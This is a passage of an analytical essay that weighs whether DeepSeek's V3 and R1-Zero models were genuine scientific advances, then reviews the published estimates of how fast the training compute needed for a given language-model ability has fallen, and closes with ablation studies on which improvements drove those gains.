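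At face value, V3 beat the trend against every model except GPT-4. But V3 was clearly stronger than the original GPT-4, so its saving at equal ability was more than a factor of 6. The largest reliable gap is with Llama 3.1 405B, but that model was inefficient because Meta had chosen a dense design to keep training stable. Liang similarly estimated in the 2024 interview that Llama's structure was two generations behind the world's best in training efficiency and inference cost.

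Liang also estimated that the best Chinese models needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training, and another factor of two to data. If he was right, a Chinese company could cut its training compute to a quarter just by catching up with the best foreign models. V3's advantage over Qwen, a Chinese model that it also beat on most tests, could come mostly from catching up in this way.

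Hassabis's claim depends most on how V3 compares with the best closed models, and the evidence for that comparison is thin. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, from December 2024, estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size. American companies had therefore found large savings before V3 appeared. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's model for its performance, but he gave no figures. If the compute used for GPT-4o was a quarter of Epoch AI's guess, V3's saving would shrink to a factor of about 3, not far above the trend.

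So V3 was exceptional among models with published training details, but its competitors haven't released the numbers needed to tell whether it was exceptional among all models.

### What R1-Zero demonstrated

The strongest case for new science concerns R1-Zero, which Amodei's essay does not mention. A reader of a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected to the omission. The reader quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, which considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1".

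Developers usually had a model imitate worked examples before they started reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They gave V3's base model a short template that asked for reasoning and then an answer. They rewarded correct answers and the right format, regardless of how the model reasoned. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

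On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it started to check its own steps and try other approaches, although the reward was not based on either.

The phrase "without worked examples" applies only to the stage that DeepSeek skipped. V3's base model was trained on an enormous amount of text, which must have included many solved problems, and it could already solve some AIME questions. The experiment therefore shows that a strong base model can get much better at reasoning with no demonstrations beyond those in its pretraining data, which outsiders could not have been sure of before. It does not show that rewards alone can produce reasoning.

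The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in Nature in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. During review, DeepSeek added technical detail, including the kinds of training data it used, and described the model in less humanlike terms.

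Peer review checks whether the methods support the results, so it is weak evidence that DeepSeek was first. The work's influence is better evidence that researchers learned something new from it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that R1 might have influenced almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested that reinforcement learning alone could give very high performance.

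OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, and announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. Competitors then knew that this approach worked. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once someone had shown it was possible. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

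OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, though, and outsiders still do not know whether the training relied on worked examples. DeepSeek also had its own earlier work to build on, having published GRPO before o1 came out, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for first showing that this kind of training could produce a much better model, and DeepSeek for a public experiment that others could examine and repeat, which is a large part of what people normally mean by science.

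### What kind of originality does DeepSeek want?

Liang has been modest about DeepSeek's achievements. Asked in 2024 why V2 had surprised Silicon Valley, he said it was "quite ordinary" among the many innovations made in the United States every day. He thought people were surprised because a Chinese company was contributing. In his view, the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, and a company that only followed others would never close it.

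Liang's current aim is more ambitious. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses leaked minutes of an investor meeting that circulated in July 2026. Liang told the investors that the most important open problem was learning, by which he meant models that keep acquiring knowledge on their own without depending on carefully prepared data. He admitted that he and his team did not yet know how to do it. Management tries to keep assigned work below half of employees' time and lets them spend the rest on their own research if compute is available.

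A solution to that problem would count as a breakthrough under almost any definition, but so far it is only a goal.

### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

A different objection is that DeepSeek obtained part of its models' ability from competitors through distillation. Sun and Mackenzie noted in February 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI in this way. Hassabis said that DeepSeek seemed to have relied on some Western models, but gave no specifics.

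OpenAI formally accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on February 12, 2026, and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In October, International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek had trained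 newer models on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra.

During the Nature review, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which already contained text written by AI. Huan Sun found this rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought the successful replications showed that copying was not needed to explain R1's performance.

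The denial is fairly narrow. It covers reasoning examples for R1, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek deliberately used other outputs for V3, and it predates the accusations about later models. Publishing the training data would be the best way to settle the matter, but DeepSeek has not done so. There is, however, a practical reason to believe the company about R1's reasoning. Amodei, who took no position on distillation, mentions in a footnote that o1 showed users only its final answers, so the reasoning DeepSeek would have wanted to copy was hidden.

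Distillation would weaken the claims about DeepSeek's compute savings much more than the claims about its methods. It could have raised V3's test scores for a given amount of compute, making the saving in the trend test look larger than DeepSeek's own methods achieved. Latent attention, DualPipe and the bias method are ways of building and running a model, which distillation could not have produced.

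### How followers catch up

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks more generally how a company could keep pace with competitors that have ten times its compute. It could invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these helps it catch up only if it gains more than the leaders do. If both sides become twice as efficient, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

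Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO as signs of great research taste, and suggests that scarce compute encourages risky ideas. A small company also loses less from a failed experiment than a leader does. On balance, Epoch AI still expects the leaders to invent more, because they can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Amodei denies that export controls were the main reason DeepSeek innovated. That is hard to accept for its communication work, much of which dealt directly with the H800's slow connections, but more plausible for latent attention, which would have been useful on any chip.

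Copying methods is quicker than inventing them, but it still takes time and compute. Epoch AI's example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar program within seven months. Their program used roughly half the compute and scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still have to do research despite what they learn from the leaders.

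Training on a leader's outputs, known as distillation, probably helps most. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3. The gap was wider on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at 62.1 percent against 71.5. The training used only about 4 billion tokens of examples. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it.

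The same analysis puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount guessed for o1. DeepSeek seems to have used all the legitimate routes at once, designing its own attention mechanism, borrowing most of its other components and following OpenAI into reasoning models. How much of the tenfold difference each route explains depends partly on the role of distillation, which is unresolved.

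### Which parts of the engineering view hold?

Hassabis and Amodei were right that V3 was mainly an engineering achievement. Most of its components were refinements of published methods, and the difficult part was making them work together in a very large model on restricted chips. They were probably also right that V3 did not change the economics of AI, since its cost was close to Amodei's trend. The stronger claim that DeepSeek was not an outlier in efficiency remains unproven, because V3 was much more efficient than comparable open models and the figures for closed models are missing.

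Hassabis went too far when he said there was no scientific advance. Latent attention was a modest new design, and R1-Zero gave researchers a result that OpenAI may have had but did not share. Neither was a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, and OpenAI had already succeeded in training models to reason at length.

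## How fast has the computing needed for a given ability fallen?

The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and its competitors assumed that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 4 each year. Older studies support that range, but the main estimates published since 2025 run from about 3 to about 60 per year. These estimates differ partly because they are uncertain and partly because researchers use the same name for different measurements.

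Researchers cannot observe the quality of a model's software directly, so they measure the model's capability, estimate how much compute its developer used, and treat any improvement that compute does not explain as software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with productivity in economics, which is the growth left over after counting labour and capital. Errors in measuring capability or compute also end up in the estimate of software progress, and for AI models those errors are large.

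### Early measurements in images and translation

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt later open-source programs to measure how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best program of 2012 for classifying photographs in a collection called ImageNet. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, which is a factor of 1.7 a year.

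Progress was faster in translation. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model at translating English into French with 61 times less compute, according to Ho and colleagues. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of almost 4 a year.

The result also depends on the accuracy level researchers choose. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) repeated the measurement at several levels. At 60 percent accuracy, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, or about 3-fold a year. At 88 percent, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year. The 88 percent figure cannot be a real trend, and probably reflects a few models that appeared close together. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore preferred to fit one statistical model to all the results, which gave a halving time of about 9 months.

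### Ho and colleagues' scaling law

Ho and colleagues used the same approach for language models in 2024. They collected results from about 200 papers and their own tests for more than 400 models dating from 2012 to 2023, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers had used for decades.

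In the usual scaling law, they replaced the number of parameters N and of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow with time:

N_eff = N × e^(a × t)

D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If two models of the same size are trained on the same amount of text in different years, the later one behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text, so its loss is lower. The fitting program searches for the values of a, b and the other constants that best reproduce the observed losses.

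Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the amount of training data, D. If parameter efficiency grows at an annual rate a and data efficiency at b, effective compute grows at a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

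Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model by leaving out one result at a time and checking how well the rest predicted it. The version they preferred gave a halving time of 8.4 months, and the ten best versions together gave 7.8. In their paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they round this to 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. If the halving time is T months, the computing needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. The central estimate is therefore 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

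In the same study, Ho and colleagues calculated that better pretraining software improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This is equivalent to the halving time, since a factor of 22,000 is 14.4 halvings, which take 9.4 years at 7.8 months each.

Over 9.4 years, small errors in the halving time produce enormous errors in the total gain. A halving time of 22 months gives only a 35-fold gain, while one of 2 months gives a gain of about 10^17. No comparison in the data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Observing one would have required training a 2014 design with a vast amount of compute, which nobody did.

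Ho and colleagues also checked whether progress had sped up. They allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a given year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. The halving time was shorter after each of these dates, but the difference was large only for 2017. They had too little data to detect a modest change.

### Estimates from broader tests

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test of a modern model. Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, cover more abilities, but each one distinguishes well between models for only a short time, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them correctly.

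Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

expected score = σ(s × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on the same scale if other models took both of their tests.

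The next step separates software from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way, so the differences between them should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by an estimated factor of 6 a year.

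The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, because extra compute helped those models less and the calculation attributes the rest of the improvement to software. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different and trust that result less. Their simple regression of capability on compute and release date also gave 20. When they estimated k from all models instead of the Llama families, the rate fell to 2.7, but this method probably attributes some of the effect of better software to compute.

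*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures ability by the length of tasks. The evaluation group METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

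Whitfill and colleagues then estimated how much of this growth compute could explain. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times as much compute made the horizon a little less than three times as long. At that rate, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year to produce the observed trend. Actual training compute grew roughly 4-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for software (95 percent interval, 2 to 37). This estimate includes some post-training and uses a measure with practical meaning, but the link between compute and the horizon was estimated from only two model families.

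### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The highest estimates come from studies of catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise, due to better software, in the best ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

Catching up could easily be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can use distillation and know that the goal is achievable. But progress could also be faster at the frontier. If extra compute helps less and less there, better software may have the same effect as a very large increase in compute.

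Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, because researchers can compare models that exist. Measuring frontier progress means estimating the result of a training run that never took place, such as one that used a 2012 method with a modern amount of computing. Researchers usually do this by training small models of several sizes with the old method and extrapolating from their results.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher picked out every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. A line through these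 models gives the yearly fall in compute for that level.

The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year. A geometric mean, weighted by how much Scher trusted each level, gave 57, which Scher rounds to 60. After also considering other studies, Scher expects a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200 (MIRI also published this summary).

Scher checked the result against a single pair of models. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with about a tenth of the compute, yet the newer model scored higher. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is equivalent to 40-fold a year. However, the newer model generates long reasoning before it answers, and the extra tokens make it cost more to run on the tests than the larger model. Inference therefore uses some of the compute saved in training.

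Anson Ho, who worked on both benchmark studies that bear his name, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 a year when all training is counted, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Ability and data | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
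|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text; 231 models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time trend | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (90% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 combined benchmarks; 179 models | Effect of compute taken from three Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families, with error) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Same data | Cheapest model at a fixed ability | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 (across levels) |
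| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | Effect of compute taken from two model families | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed ability | 16 (median), 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 (across levels) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, including post-training | Judgement from the studies above | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

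### Problems with tracing the cheapest model

This method needs few assumptions, but two or three models can determine each line, and the time between them may be very short.

Scher's level of 45 points is the clearest case. Its line starts in February 2025 with Grok 3, for which xAI used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much. The line gives a factor of 30,000 a year, even though nobody made software ten times better in that week. Leaving this level out lowers the weighted mean from 57 to about 25.

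In a related objection, a commenter on Scher's post suggested that the high result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both known for inefficient training. When Scher recalculated without them, the weighted mean fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which makes the median the better summary.

Ho, Denain and colleagues give an even more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Magic's 50-fold advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a model released in the same year, needs the same caution because it shows how far apart two developers can be at one time, not how fast the whole field improves.

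Errors in the compute estimates also push the rate up, because the method selects the model with the least compute at each level and so tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a factor of about 200 because of a few wrong entries in the database.

Some models are also missing because companies keep their compute secret. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but Scher had no reliable estimate and could not include it. Starting the trend line for that level with o1 would have made it less steep. GPT-4 is the starting point for the levels of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but Scher had no compute estimate for it either.

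The measured gains also depend on the choice of tests. The index includes tasks in which a model uses software tools, which developers hardly trained for in 2023. Older models score badly on these tasks, so the gains since then look larger than they would on a test of general knowledge, for example.

Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores without a matching gain in ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with benchmarks they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, compared with the best models' improvement of 0.55 units a year. The 0.12-unit gap could be due to chance. The test used only 19 recent benchmarks, so the reassurance is mild.

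### Problems with statistical models

A statistical model uses all the data at once, so one unusual AI model affects the estimate less. But it needs assumptions about how compute, time and ability are related, and if those assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong.

The main difficulty is that developers increased compute and improved software in the same years, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring the effect of compute within a model family, but their main estimate then depends on just twelve Llama models.

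Most of these models also leave out the possibility that savings grow with the size of the training run. If savings do grow this way, a single yearly factor combines the gains from new ideas with the added gains from using older ideas in larger training runs.

### Whitfill's objection

Another weakness of Ho and colleagues' scaling law is that it assumes every developer has the same software quality on a given date. Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the time-horizon estimate, argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this will bias the result if a developer's software quality is related to how much data or compute it uses.

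Suppose the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, as one might expect of rich companies. Their models do well for both reasons, but the statistical fit includes only dataset size, so it attributes some of the benefit of better methods to data. The estimated rate of software progress is then lower than the true rate.

The opposite relationship makes the estimate too high. A developer with better methods may use less data because it doesn't need more to beat its competitors. Large datasets then seem to help surprisingly little, and the program attributes the improvement to the passage of time instead.

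Whitfill tried both cases in a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. The true improvement in data efficiency was 45 percent a year. The calculation gave 16.5 percent when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 percent when they went with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much developers differ.

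Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. The exponent β in the scaling law determines how quickly loss falls as the dataset grows. In controlled experiments, where the method stays the same, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Calculating the growth rate of data efficiency involves dividing by β, so if their β is nine times too small, the growth rate is too high by the same factor.

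The correction applies to the growth rate in the exponent, not to the yearly factor. If it held for parameters as well as data, a halving time of 8 months would become 72 months. The yearly factor would fall from 2.8 to 1.12, and the total gain would fall from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold.

That is too low to be believable. Hernandez and Brown's translation result alone was a 61-fold gain in three years. Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about as much training compute but does much better on the knowledge test MMLU. The comparison suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Whitfill calls the ninefold correction a first pass, and Ho and colleagues instead attributed their low β to the size of the models in their data. Still, the objection means the published interval, though already wide, leaves out a serious source of error.

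Experiments would avoid the bias, since researchers can change the method while keeping everything else fixed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* comes closer to this by studying the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed loss at the lowest cost. The drawback is that the model is very small.

### Which rate is reasonable?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but their agreement is partly luck because each is for a different quantity. The 8-month figure is Ho and colleagues' result for pretraining loss. The 6-month figure is Amodei's guess of a factor of 4 a year, which includes better hardware. The 7½-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of running open models and removed the effect of cheaper chips.

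Progress also differs between abilities. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the upper limit of the scores developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limit estimated from earlier models also fitted later ones closely, but in mathematics it kept rising.

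If every ability needed several times less computing each year, later models should have exceeded the old limits on every benchmark that still had room for improvement. The study does not rule out fast progress in general, because scores level off near the top of a test and the best older models may already have been very efficient. But it is a good reason not to apply one average rate to every task.

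The best-supported figure for pretraining alone is still a factor of about 3 a year. Post-training has probably raised the overall rate since 2023. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives guesses of 4.5 for the tasks people care about and slightly less than 3 for pure prediction. Ho's guess of 10 is plausible but depends more on judgement. For catching up with an existing model, 10 to 20 fits the medians better than 60.

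Reviews published in 2026 also disagree on the number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, citing research from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 because it also counts Scher's result. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models whether automated AI research could keep accelerating. Estimates of the rate it needed differed by a factor of ten, more than for any other input to the model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives yearly growth rates for training compute and chip performance but none for software.

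A higher rate would make DeepSeek-V3 look less unusual. V3 was mostly catching up with existing models, so a catch-up rate is the fairer comparison. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, the expected saving relative to Llama 3.1 405B is a factor of 3.2, about twice the saving expected at a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Even at Scher's figure of 57 a year, it would be 5.4, less than half of V3's actual saving, although Llama was an inefficient baseline.

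## Did a few breakthroughs or many small improvements produce the gains?

Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt old methods and measured them to find out whether a few large improvements or many small ones produced the yearly gains. Earlier studies had mostly fitted trends to published results. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small models they accounted for less than 100-fold, and they attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more compute as training runs grow.

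### Testing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component of a model to measure what it contributes. Their baseline was a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
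|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each step of a layer | Normalisation after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

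Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass through the model so that they don't become too large or too small. The optimiser is the rule for changing the parameters in response to the latest prediction errors, and the learning rate sets the size of those changes.

The improvements saved less compute together than their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with older versions of the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate gains, they expected the modern version to need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. For the whole step from an LSTM, the older network that reads one token at a time, to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare testing an old component in a modern model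 to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

These figures depend somewhat on the method. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9.

Some changes are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, which is 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' total.

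### Savings that grow with compute

A small difference between two scaling laws can become a large saving in a large run. Suppose the part of the loss that training can reduce falls as C^−0.05 under an old method and as C^−0.06 under a new one, with C counted in multiples of the budget at which the two methods tie. To match an old run of size C, the new method needs a budget C′ such that:

C′^0.06 = C^0.05, so C′ = C^(5/6)

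gain = C ÷ C^(5/6) = C^(1/6)

At the budget where the methods tie, the gain is 1. At a million times that budget it is 10, and at a trillion times it is 100.

Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the scaling laws of transformers and LSTMs. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can remove, they fitted these curves to the best results at each budget:

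modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. According to the fits, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute budget. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

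By contrast, the modern transformer's newer components lower the whole curve without making it much steeper. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's 0.093. A transformer trained with the older SGD optimiser also scaled about as well as one trained with AdamW.

Earlier research is divided on whether a model's design can change the exponent. Several studies found little effect, but Droppo and Elibol, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modelling too.

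### How to divide a training budget

The other scale-dependent change is in the balance between model size and data. A developer with a given budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In their formula, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, at around 20 tokens per parameter. People call this rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. For a budget the size of GPT-3's, the two rules are far apart:

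| Division of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 510 billion | 100 billion | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla rule | 51 billion | 1,020 billion | 20 |

Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models it was based on, partly to a parameter count that left out embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers), and partly to a learning-rate schedule setting. The two rules perform almost equally well around 10^19 FLOP, so small experiments could not easily have exposed the mistake.

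Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. Their formula gives a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 11 at GPT-3's budget. But developers did not necessarily follow Kaplan's rule closely. For GPT-3's actual parameters and tokens, the same scaling law gives a factor of only about 3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule most developers used, so the historical gain from Chinchilla scaling may be smaller than they estimate.

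Chinchilla scaling produced a large gain but is hard to call a breakthrough, because it changed only the number of parameters and the amount of training data, not the model's components or the training method. It belongs near the engineering end of the range, although finding it took expensive and careful experiments.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then combined their results for a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where they add.

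| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72 percent |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16 percent |
| Mixture of experts and the small components | 2.6 | 12 percent |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100 percent |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. Small improvements could in principle have matched the 352-fold gain, but only if 32 improvements of 1.2 times each had combined perfectly.

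The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Data, tokenisers and many small, untested improvements could explain the difference. Even if small improvements explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for more than 70 percent of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale.

The fixed factor of 2 for mixture of experts may also be too low for recent models. Developers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, and Gundlach and colleagues say these methods could also have scale-dependent benefits. DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 experts in most layers, was released after the period they studied.

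### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

If savings grow with compute, researchers can measure steady software progress when nobody is improving the software. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, suppose a developer adopts the new method and then changes only its compute budget, which grows fourfold each year. A run of size C with the new method matches an old run of size C^(6/5), so its gain over the old method is C^(1/5). That gain rises by a factor of 4^(1/5), or 32 percent, every year, although researchers who used the new method as the baseline would measure no progress.

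Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained on growing budgets. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent each year, while their advantage over ordinary dense transformers stays constant at twofold.

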